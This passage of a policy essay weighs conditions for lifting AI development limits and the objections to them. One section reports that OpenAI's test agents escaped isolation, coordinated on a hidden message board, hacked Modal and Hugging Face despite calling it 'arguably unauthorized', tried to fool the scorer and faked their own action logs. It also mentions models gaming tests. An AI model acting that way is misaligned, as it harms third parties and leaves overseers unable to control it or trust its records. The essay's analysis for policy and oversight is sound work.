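| Choice | Chance of catastrophe | Expected harm ($ billion) | Cost of waiting ($ billion) | Total ($ billion) |
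|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relax now | 4% | 400 | 0 | 400 |
| Wait a year, controls no better | 4% | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Wait a year, controls somewhat better | 3% | 300 | 100 | 400 |
| Wait a year, controls much better | 2% | 200 | 100 | 300 |
| Wait three years, controls much better | 2% | 200 | 300 | 500 |

To break even, each year of waiting has to reduce the chance of catastrophe by 1 percentage point. Nobody has measured how much waiting actually reduces the risk, and the result also depends on the other figures. If the catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, a reduction of 0.1 points a year would be enough. If waiting cost $1 trillion a year, perhaps because it delayed new medicines that better models would quickly produce, a year's wait wouldn't be worth it even if it removed the risk entirely.

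Permanence matters because it makes the harm so large. Suppose the developer could recall the model at the first sign of trouble and prevent three quarters of the damage. Relaxing now would then cost $100 billion on average, less than the $150 billion cost of the best option for waiting.

Permanence alone doesn't justify this precondition, because a delay has only drawbacks if the controls don't improve. The argument also requires that better controls on misuse and theft would reduce the danger, and that companies would improve them sooner if relaxing the limit depended on it. It would be much weaker if equally capable models appeared elsewhere on the same date whether or not the licensed developers waited. Long waits are also harder to justify because rebuilding models is getting cheaper.

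### Companies pay for what the rules reward

Misuse mostly harms people outside the company that made the model, so the company has reason to spend less on safeguards than the public would want. But it gains a great deal from permission to build a better model. If better safeguards are the only way to get that permission, the company should be willing to pay for them. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest giving AI companies incentives to detect and prevent malicious use, though not this one. A waiting period gives a company no incentive to improve its safeguards, because it ends on the same day whatever the company does.

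There is some evidence of underspending. OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing* describes an emergency security drive that involved more than 250 people and over 100 service areas, and closed 53 urgent or high-priority issues on its first day. OpenAI could probably have dealt with some of these earlier if it had given the work the same priority.

The release of Fable 5 is the closest thing to a trial of the incentive. According to MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, Anthropic announced on 7 April that it would not release Mythos publicly. On 9 June it released Fable 5, a version with safeguards that block sensitive questions about hacking and biology. Anthropic wanted to sell a model, and it put the safeguards in place in about two months. But it had set the condition itself, and it also decided when it had met the condition.

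Three days later, the government's export order led Anthropic to withdraw the model, and reversals like that weaken the incentive.

A company will also look for the cheapest way to pass the test. If approval two months sooner is worth $1 billion, it could spend $300 million on better filters, or try to pass for $30 million by lobbying and training its model against the testers' usual attacks. The incentive would not be working if companies spent more on safeguards but outside testers found those safeguards no harder to defeat.

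### The defenders window

Brockman argues that trusted defenders can get the newest models some months before hackers have open-weight ones that are nearly as good, so defenders should use that time to find and fix as many security flaws as they can. Brockman tried this on a personal website, where GPT-5.6 Sol found 13 problems in about 15 minutes and spent an hour fixing them.

Larger systems take longer to fix. In its security drive, OpenAI found that 37 percent of the reported flaws were duplicates, and that some fixes its engineers had approved were not yet running everywhere. Gizmodo reports that Oracle released nearly 1,450 patches in one month, which its customers then had to install. It also quotes Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of the widely used program cURL, who thinks AI models are very good at finding bugs but worse at judging which ones are serious.

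OpenAI's open letter *A call for collective action on cyber defense* warns that some essential services lack the staff or budget to act. If a hospital needs a year to replace its old systems and open-weight models are four to seven months behind frontier models, the hospital will be exposed for five to eight months.

Brockman concludes that defenders should hurry, not that anyone should stop developing AI. OpenAI has also argued against limiting models with hacking skills to very few approved partners, saying "Attackers will not wait." Slowing frontier development could shorten the defenders' lead, because open models would catch up with the best closed ones. A slowdown would help defenders if it also slowed open developers, for instance by leaving them with weaker models to distil, or if defenders mainly needed time to use the tools they already had.

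Controls on misuse and theft protect defenders' head start, which lasts only while attackers lack the model. A thief who steals the weights catches up at once, as does anyone who learns a universal jailbreak. An official who wants defenders to benefit from the next model therefore has good reason to demand strong security before a company trains it and strong access controls before it goes on sale.

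Misuse and proliferation controls must not stop defenders from using AI models. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Delangue told the UN Security Council that safeguards on closed American models had blocked his team's attempt to use those models to defend Hugging Face.

A head start may help defenders much less in biology. Barnett and Scher are pessimistic about relying on better defences there because biological weapons seem much easier to build than to defend against. Even for hacking, the argument would look weak if most of the serious flaws defenders found in 2026 were still unpatched on systems in use a year later.

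### What inspectors can see

A precondition is useful only if someone can check whether it has been met. Inspectors can test a company's controls with dummy weights and planted accounts. They can't directly see what a model is trying to achieve, and a model with bad aims might behave well because it recognises a test. This suggests that relaxing limits should depend first on controls that inspectors can observe. Hendrycks and colleagues make part of this argument when they point out that governments can track chips because chips, unlike algorithms and data, are physical objects.

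These controls are still hard to check, as the wide range of chip-smuggling estimates shows. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish "tame" problems, which have clear criteria for success, from "wicked" ones, which don't. A precondition would depend on both kinds. They classify training a model to refuse harmful requests as tame, and coordination between countries and checks on customers' identities as wicked.

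They also suggest that AI systems could inspect a rival's code and commands on site and report only whether the project complied, so neither side would have to reveal its secrets. They call this idea speculative. Each side would have to trust the AI inspector, which brings back the problem of judging a model's aims.

Relying on controls that inspectors can see would lose most of its advantage if researchers found a reliable way to read a model's aims from its internal workings, or if companies that had passed the theft tests turned out to have lost their real weights anyway. The fact that misuse controls are easier to check also doesn't make misuse the greater danger.

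### A danger both governments fear

The United States and China can disagree about loss of control and still agree that terrorists shouldn't have an AI that can help them design a virus. They may therefore accept a condition on misuse and proliferation even if they can't agree on a halt. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that all nations have an interest in limiting terrorists' AI capabilities. Rivals have cooperated on this basis before. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) reports that in the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation.

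In May 2026 the United States and China seemed to be moving in this direction. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reported that at their summit in Beijing they were planning a protocol to keep malicious non-state groups from exploiting the most powerful models. In September they agreed to hold a dialogue on AI risks and set up a channel for reporting incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing models before release.

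After the November summit in Shenzhen, however, Bessent emphasised a different agreement, that humans should be involved in any major military action. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also reports that he sees American companies staying ahead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

The governments may find it easier to agree about human control than about proliferation. Xi said in September, standing next to Trump, that AI development must always remain under human control. But Washington also uses chip controls to hold back China itself, and it tightened them in the week of the Shenzhen summit. Roytburg reports that Pakistan, a member of China's new AI cooperation organisation, warned the Security Council that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology".

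Open release may be an even harder subject. It is probably the easiest way for a terrorist to get a capable model, but almost all Chinese models are open. MacCarthy and Schonander advise the United States against using the talks to press China to restrict open models, because Beijing would see this as an attempt to make China less competitive. So although both governments want to keep dangerous AI from terrorists, they disagree about one of the most important ways to do it.

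They might still accept something narrower. Amodei asked the Security Council to begin with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and then to develop ways of verifying them. Gilad Abiri's Caixin opinion article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) proposes that China and the United States discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

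MacCarthy and Schonander propose that each government adopt safety measures for its own reasons, not in exchange for concessions. The two countries could then have similar preconditions without a treaty, though neither could enforce the other's. A Chinese rule requiring developers to test open-weight models for biological and hacking capabilities before publishing them would be strong evidence that this approach can work. If Beijing instead lets companies publish increasingly capable models without such tests, its fear of terrorists is probably not yet strong enough to support a shared precondition.

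## What are the objections, and how good are the replies?

The argument for the precondition is that it would stop people who would misuse AI, but no such person was behind the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. To people who mainly fear loss of control, such as Scher and colleagues, the precondition guards against the lesser danger. Other critics think it would itself do harm by concentrating power, helping China or delaying new medicines.

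### The attack nobody ordered

OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent (a copy of a model working on a task) has to use a known weakness in a piece of software to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag. OpenAI (2026) said in its first statement that it had turned off the filters that normally block hacking to measure the models' full ability. It had also tried to keep the agents off the internet and apart from each other.

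Agents had been getting around both restrictions during training since May. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they left each other messages on an internal server that supplied software, and used the same server to reach the internet. One team at OpenAI noticed some of this in late May. In early July the agents' activity crashed the server, and security staff repaired it. The people in charge of the repair didn't know about the message board, and the tests resumed. By 8 July the agents had a new board and were back on the internet.

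METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents on the main board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. Many of these agents had tasks that could not be solved in the intended way. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the board.

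The agents soon worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. But they wrongly assumed that the automatic scorer would also check their method, so they looked for ways to fool it. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI first reported that the agents were seeking the test answers, but METR concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the scorer worked.

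One agent had already taken over a customer's application on Modal, another cloud company. At Hugging Face, agents used stolen credentials and previously unknown flaws to run their own code on dozens of servers. Some wrote in their reasoning that this went beyond their task, and one called it "arguably unauthorized", but they carried on. OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm only on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face announced the break-in without knowing whose model was responsible.

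Customer checks were irrelevant here. Filters against hacking might have helped, but OpenAI had switched them off. A precondition would require more tests of that kind, because uplift trials without safeguards and attempts to steal dummy weights with the best AI models both involve running capable models with fewer restraints than usual. Unless testers contain those models better than OpenAI did, the precondition could itself lead to another such incident.

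A law can also overlook this danger. The AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of Congress introduced two days after OpenAI admitted its role, would require large developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models. But *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* notes that developers would have to report only incidents that happened outside structured testing, and this one began inside it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that, across all the major AI companies, METR has documented dozens of other cases of agents clearly violating their developers' or users' intentions.

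Supporters can reply that the precondition is necessary, not sufficient. Some of the controls would also help with loss of control of AI systems, since a cap on the data leaving a data centre would stop an agent from copying out its own weights as well as a thief from stealing them.

The reply is logically sound but may fail politically. A company that has spent heavily on passing the test will press officials to treat a pass as permission. Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, gives a related warning in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). She suspects that some people campaign against misuse because stopping terrorists sounds more respectable than their real worry, an AI takeover. If they win a law aimed only at terrorists, they will have little basis for keeping the limit once officials decide that terrorists can't get the models. The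 law would need a separate condition on loss of control from the start.

### Preparing for capabilities that will spread anyway

Toner's main objection is that governments can't keep a fixed capability away from everyone for long. They can watch the frontier, because only a few developers have enough chips to reach it. But stopping terrorists from getting help with smallpox means restricting the same level of ability indefinitely, while the cost of reaching it keeps falling. She asks readers to imagine that a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium each year. Eventually inspectors would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become more invasive and less effective.

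Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, argued that controlling which systems exist and how they spread becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows. By June 2026, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, seemed to agree about AI's hacking abilities. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, reads their joint warning as an admission that nobody can now confine these abilities to people with good intentions.

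The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further than Toner. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they tell policymakers to reject nonproliferation and invest in resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. They think nonproliferation makes society more fragile. If most products depend on a few models, one flaw can affect all of them, as when computer worms spread through Windows machines in the 2000s. And a country that relies on keeping models secret will be unprepared when one leaks.

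Kapoor and Narayanan's later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, points out that automated tools have for years been far better than people at finding certain software flaws. Anyone could download these tools, yet they came to be used mainly for defense. The comparison looks weaker since GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a well-defended network unaided, which those tools could not do. Kapoor and Narayanan also concede that teenagers could bring down major shopping sites in the early years of the internet, and that hospitals, schools and power grids will be at real risk this time.

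Resilience has a poor record so far. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* finds that the models released since April 2026 have sped up the discovery of flaws but not their repair. The Trump administration has proposed cutting $700 million from the federal cybersecurity agency's 2027 budget, according to the Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026). Kapoor and Narayanan's explanation is that resilience needs money and cooperation from many public bodies, whereas a president acting alone can restrict an AI company.

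The two sides are closer than their slogans suggest. Toner favours limited delays in the spread of new capabilities, and Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing models before release could give defenders time. She calls the time available an "adaptation buffer". It starts when people can clearly foresee a dangerous capability and ends when the capability is widely available, so

time to prepare = warning before the first model has it + gap before everyone else does.

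Suppose evaluators can predict a capability six months before the first model has it, and open-weight models catch up five months after that model. Defenders then have 11 months to prepare. If they need 18, a limit would have to delay the first model by another seven months, and this would work only if open-weight models were also delayed by seven months.

Preparedness could therefore be a separate precondition. Before a limit is relaxed, the government might have to show that most hospitals install urgent security fixes within a week, that DNA suppliers catch disguised orders, and that factories can produce vaccines and masks quickly. Unlike filters, these defences work against every model, including stolen and downloaded ones.

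But an AI company can't repair a hospital's computers or make Congress pay for vaccines. If preparedness were the only condition, a company could go ahead without any filters once hospitals were ready. Until then, it might wait years for public funding, however good its filters were. Preparedness makes more sense as the government's part of the condition, alongside the tests that each company has to pass. Toner, Kapoor and Narayanan are right that controls can't be the permanent defence, but defenders still need the extra months that controls can give them.

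### Who gains from the controls?

Large companies with closed models can most easily afford elaborate safety tests and are most likely to pass them. Lawfare warns that the threshold for releasing an open model "may be prohibitively high". Narayanan and Kapoor add that if only a few companies can build advanced models, only their employees will have the access that some safety research requires.

Open-weight developers and their suppliers have organised against such rules. After the Hugging Face attack, Nvidia launched an alliance of more than 40 companies and other organisations to promote open security tools. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* describes the alliance as mostly a lobbying effort.

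The alliance has a real grievance, since the filters on commercial models couldn't distinguish Hugging Face's defenders from attackers. But Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explicitly denies that this is an argument against safeguards. The filters' failure is a better argument for vetting defenders before they need help, since OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its programme for trusted defenders only after the attack.

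Controls can also be unfair when they are hidden from users. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, if a request looked like distillation, the company sent it to a weaker model without telling the user. AI researchers objected, and two days later Anthropic apologised and made the switch visible, the Stimson Center reports. A precondition that rewarded companies for preventing distillation would give them more reason to reroute requests secretly, so it should also require them to tell users.

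Dave Karpf, a scholar of political communication, objects to letting AI companies set the pace at all. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he accepts that Amodei is sincere but argues that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic, which already does much of what it wants the government to require of its competitors. He also doubts the value of embedded evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000, and he expects that an evaluator who sits beside its staff and earns a fifth as much will eventually apply to join them. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron before Enron collapsed.

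This objection is strong against Anthropic's self-imposed holds but much weaker against a legal precondition. A public office like the one in the sample clause would address most of Karpf's complaint, though it would need to pay its testers well enough to keep them.

A public office is also a risk, because governments can misuse AI too. The Stimson Center notes that the export order against Fable and Mythos followed a public clash between the government and Anthropic over military use of Claude. Officials had a safety reason for the order because Amazon had just told them about a jailbreak, but outsiders couldn't easily tell whether the government was also punishing Anthropic.

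Platformer describes the Pentagon's demand that AI companies allow "all lawful use cases", even though almost no federal law governs military AI. A government that took this view could use licensing to protect the public from criminals while using the same models for mass surveillance. Published tests and a right of appeal would make it harder for officials to favour one company over another, but they wouldn't restrain the government's own use of AI. That restraint would take separate laws on surveillance and weapons, and supporters of the precondition have no good reply to this objection until they support those laws too.

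Kapoor and Narayanan also ask how far supporters of restrictions would go, and whether they would ban open weights, approve every new model or restrict the movement of researchers. The question is relevant because the MIRI draft would have governments approve training runs and keep track of where researchers work. But leaving everything to the companies is arbitrary too. The Centre for Future Generations points out that one company can withhold a model as too dangerous while another publishes one just as capable.

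### The race with China

If American companies have to meet conditions that Chinese ones don't, China may take the lead. Amodei shares this worry but thinks companies could slow down together without giving up the American lead. In a paper on the United States and China in 2028, Anthropic says American innovation gave democracies their lead in computing and urges them not to squander it.

The AI Futures Project thinks the lead is too short for this, which is why it wants a deal with China. Lifland adds that an American pause before the negotiations would help convince Beijing that the United States is serious.

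The White House has tried to cooperate and compete with Beijing at the same time. Their talks revive a dialogue on AI safety that had stopped in 2024, according to Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026). But neither the talks nor the White House's voluntary domestic testing scheme commits the United States to slowing down, and the White House has kept its chip controls.

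How much a precondition would affect the race with China depends on the limit attached to it. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* starts from a tenfold American advantage in computing and estimates that the concrete rules safety advocates want would affect the race by perhaps 1 or 2 percent. A serious development limit would have a much larger effect. In Larsen and Dean's example, capabilities research falls from 64 to 19 percent of a company's computing. If every American company made the same cut and Chinese companies changed nothing, a tenfold American advantage in research computing would shrink to about threefold.

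However, part of the precondition would protect the lead by making theft less likely. Suppose a theft would erase a lead of 180 days. A pause to improve security that sets progress back by three days, roughly Lifland's estimate for Anthropic's training delay, is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of theft by at least 1.7 percentage points. A pause that sets progress back by six weeks would have to reduce it by about 23 points.

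Controls also carry a commercial risk. The Stimson Center warns that after Washington's order cut off foreign users' access to Fable and Mythos, other countries may prefer Chinese models that Washington cannot switch off.

So the objection is strong against a long limit that only the United States accepts, but weak against a short one that ends when a company has secured its weights. A government that wanted to hold back development for years would have to get China's agreement, as the AI Futures Project says, or accept losing the lead.

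### A temporary limit that never ends

Another objection is that nobody will ever satisfy the condition. The checklists above contain nine tests for misuse and ten for proliferation. If the results were independent and each test had a 95 percent chance of being passed, the chance of passing all 19 would be only 38 percent. At 90 percent each, it would be 14 percent.

Proliferation is harder to control than misuse. A company can repair its filters and try again, but cheaper training makes dangerous models easier to build every year, whatever the company does. If officials refuse to relax the limit until proliferation is under control, that condition may become harder to meet over time. Kapoor and Narayanan expect a similar pattern on a larger scale, in which each new digital technology leads to demands for more restrictions until governments have permanent power over what people may build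 and publish.

Keeping limits on AI development until misuse and proliferation controls are in place could harm patients by delaying cures. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If he is right, even a year's delay could lead to a great many deaths, which would be much less visible than an attack.

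One reply is that a development limit leaves existing models in use. Scientists could keep using them to design drugs, and clinical trials would take years in any case. This reduces the loss but doesn't remove it, because better models might find treatments that current ones can't. It is somewhat reassuring that Amodei, who expects so much from AI in medicine, still wants to slow down.

A better answer is to have officials decide whether keeping the limit would still reduce the danger, rather than whether proliferation has stopped. Once a comparable model is freely available and the company's own tests are satisfactory, keeping the company below that level may achieve very little. Legislators could also make the scheme lapse after, say, three years unless they vote to renew it. The limit might then end before the controls were ready, which a precondition is meant to prevent, but elected politicians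 would have to take responsibility for that choice.

Narayanan and Kapoor would probably prefer to settle the question by a vote rather than a calculation. They argue that probabilities of AI catastrophe have no sound basis, because there are no similar past events to count and no precise model, and that nobody can reliably estimate the benefits lost through restrictions either. This is a fair criticism of any calculation that weighs a year's delay against a small chance of disaster, including the earlier illustration. But it applies equally to a confident claim that the lost benefits would outweigh the risk.

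The objection defeats any condition that requires permanently preventing proliferation. It is much weaker against tests of a company's filters and security, provided officials set a standard that a competent company can meet.

### Passing the test while the danger remains

OpenAI's repair of its server in July is a small example of the opposite failure. Staff found a fault, fixed it and resumed testing, but they had not addressed the underlying cause, and within days the agents were attacking other companies. An official with a checklist could make the same mistake by confirming only that a company had fixed every known fault.

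The models may interfere with the evidence. METR found that agents trying to fool a scorer had researched ways to edit or fake the records of their own actions, and that about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated contained successful fakes, all on a small scale. An assessor who relies on a model's logs to decide whether a safeguard worked could face the same problem, so the logs should come from a system the model can't reach.

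METR's investigation also shows how hard it is to check a company from outside. Three people spent six days at OpenAI. The transcripts were so long that they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could redact any non-public information, though METR says it removed nothing important to the conclusions without a note. METR also admits that, while editing the report, it considered whether companies might stop inviting investigators, a worry that an official with a legal right of entry would not have.

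A company might also keep retaking the test until it passes. If a company with weak controls has a 10 percent chance of passing by luck each time, it has a 65 percent chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. The testers should therefore count every attempt, and the company should have to explain what it changed after a failure.

A stricter test would let through fewer companies with inadequate controls, but it would also hold back more companies with adequate ones. The following figures are invented and based on 200 applications, half of them from companies with adequate controls.

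| Test | Adequate companies that pass | Inadequate companies that pass | Share of passes that are mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 90 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 18% |
| Strict | 60 of 100 | 5 of 100 | 8% |
| More accurate | 90 of 100 | 5 of 100 | 5% |

Replacing the lenient test with the strict one prevents 15 wrong approvals but causes 30 more wrong refusals. People who fear a permanent limit and people who fear an easy pass will disagree about which to use, but both should want a test more accurate than either. That test would need more testers, more time and full access to the company's records, and the government would have to pay for them before the first application arrived.
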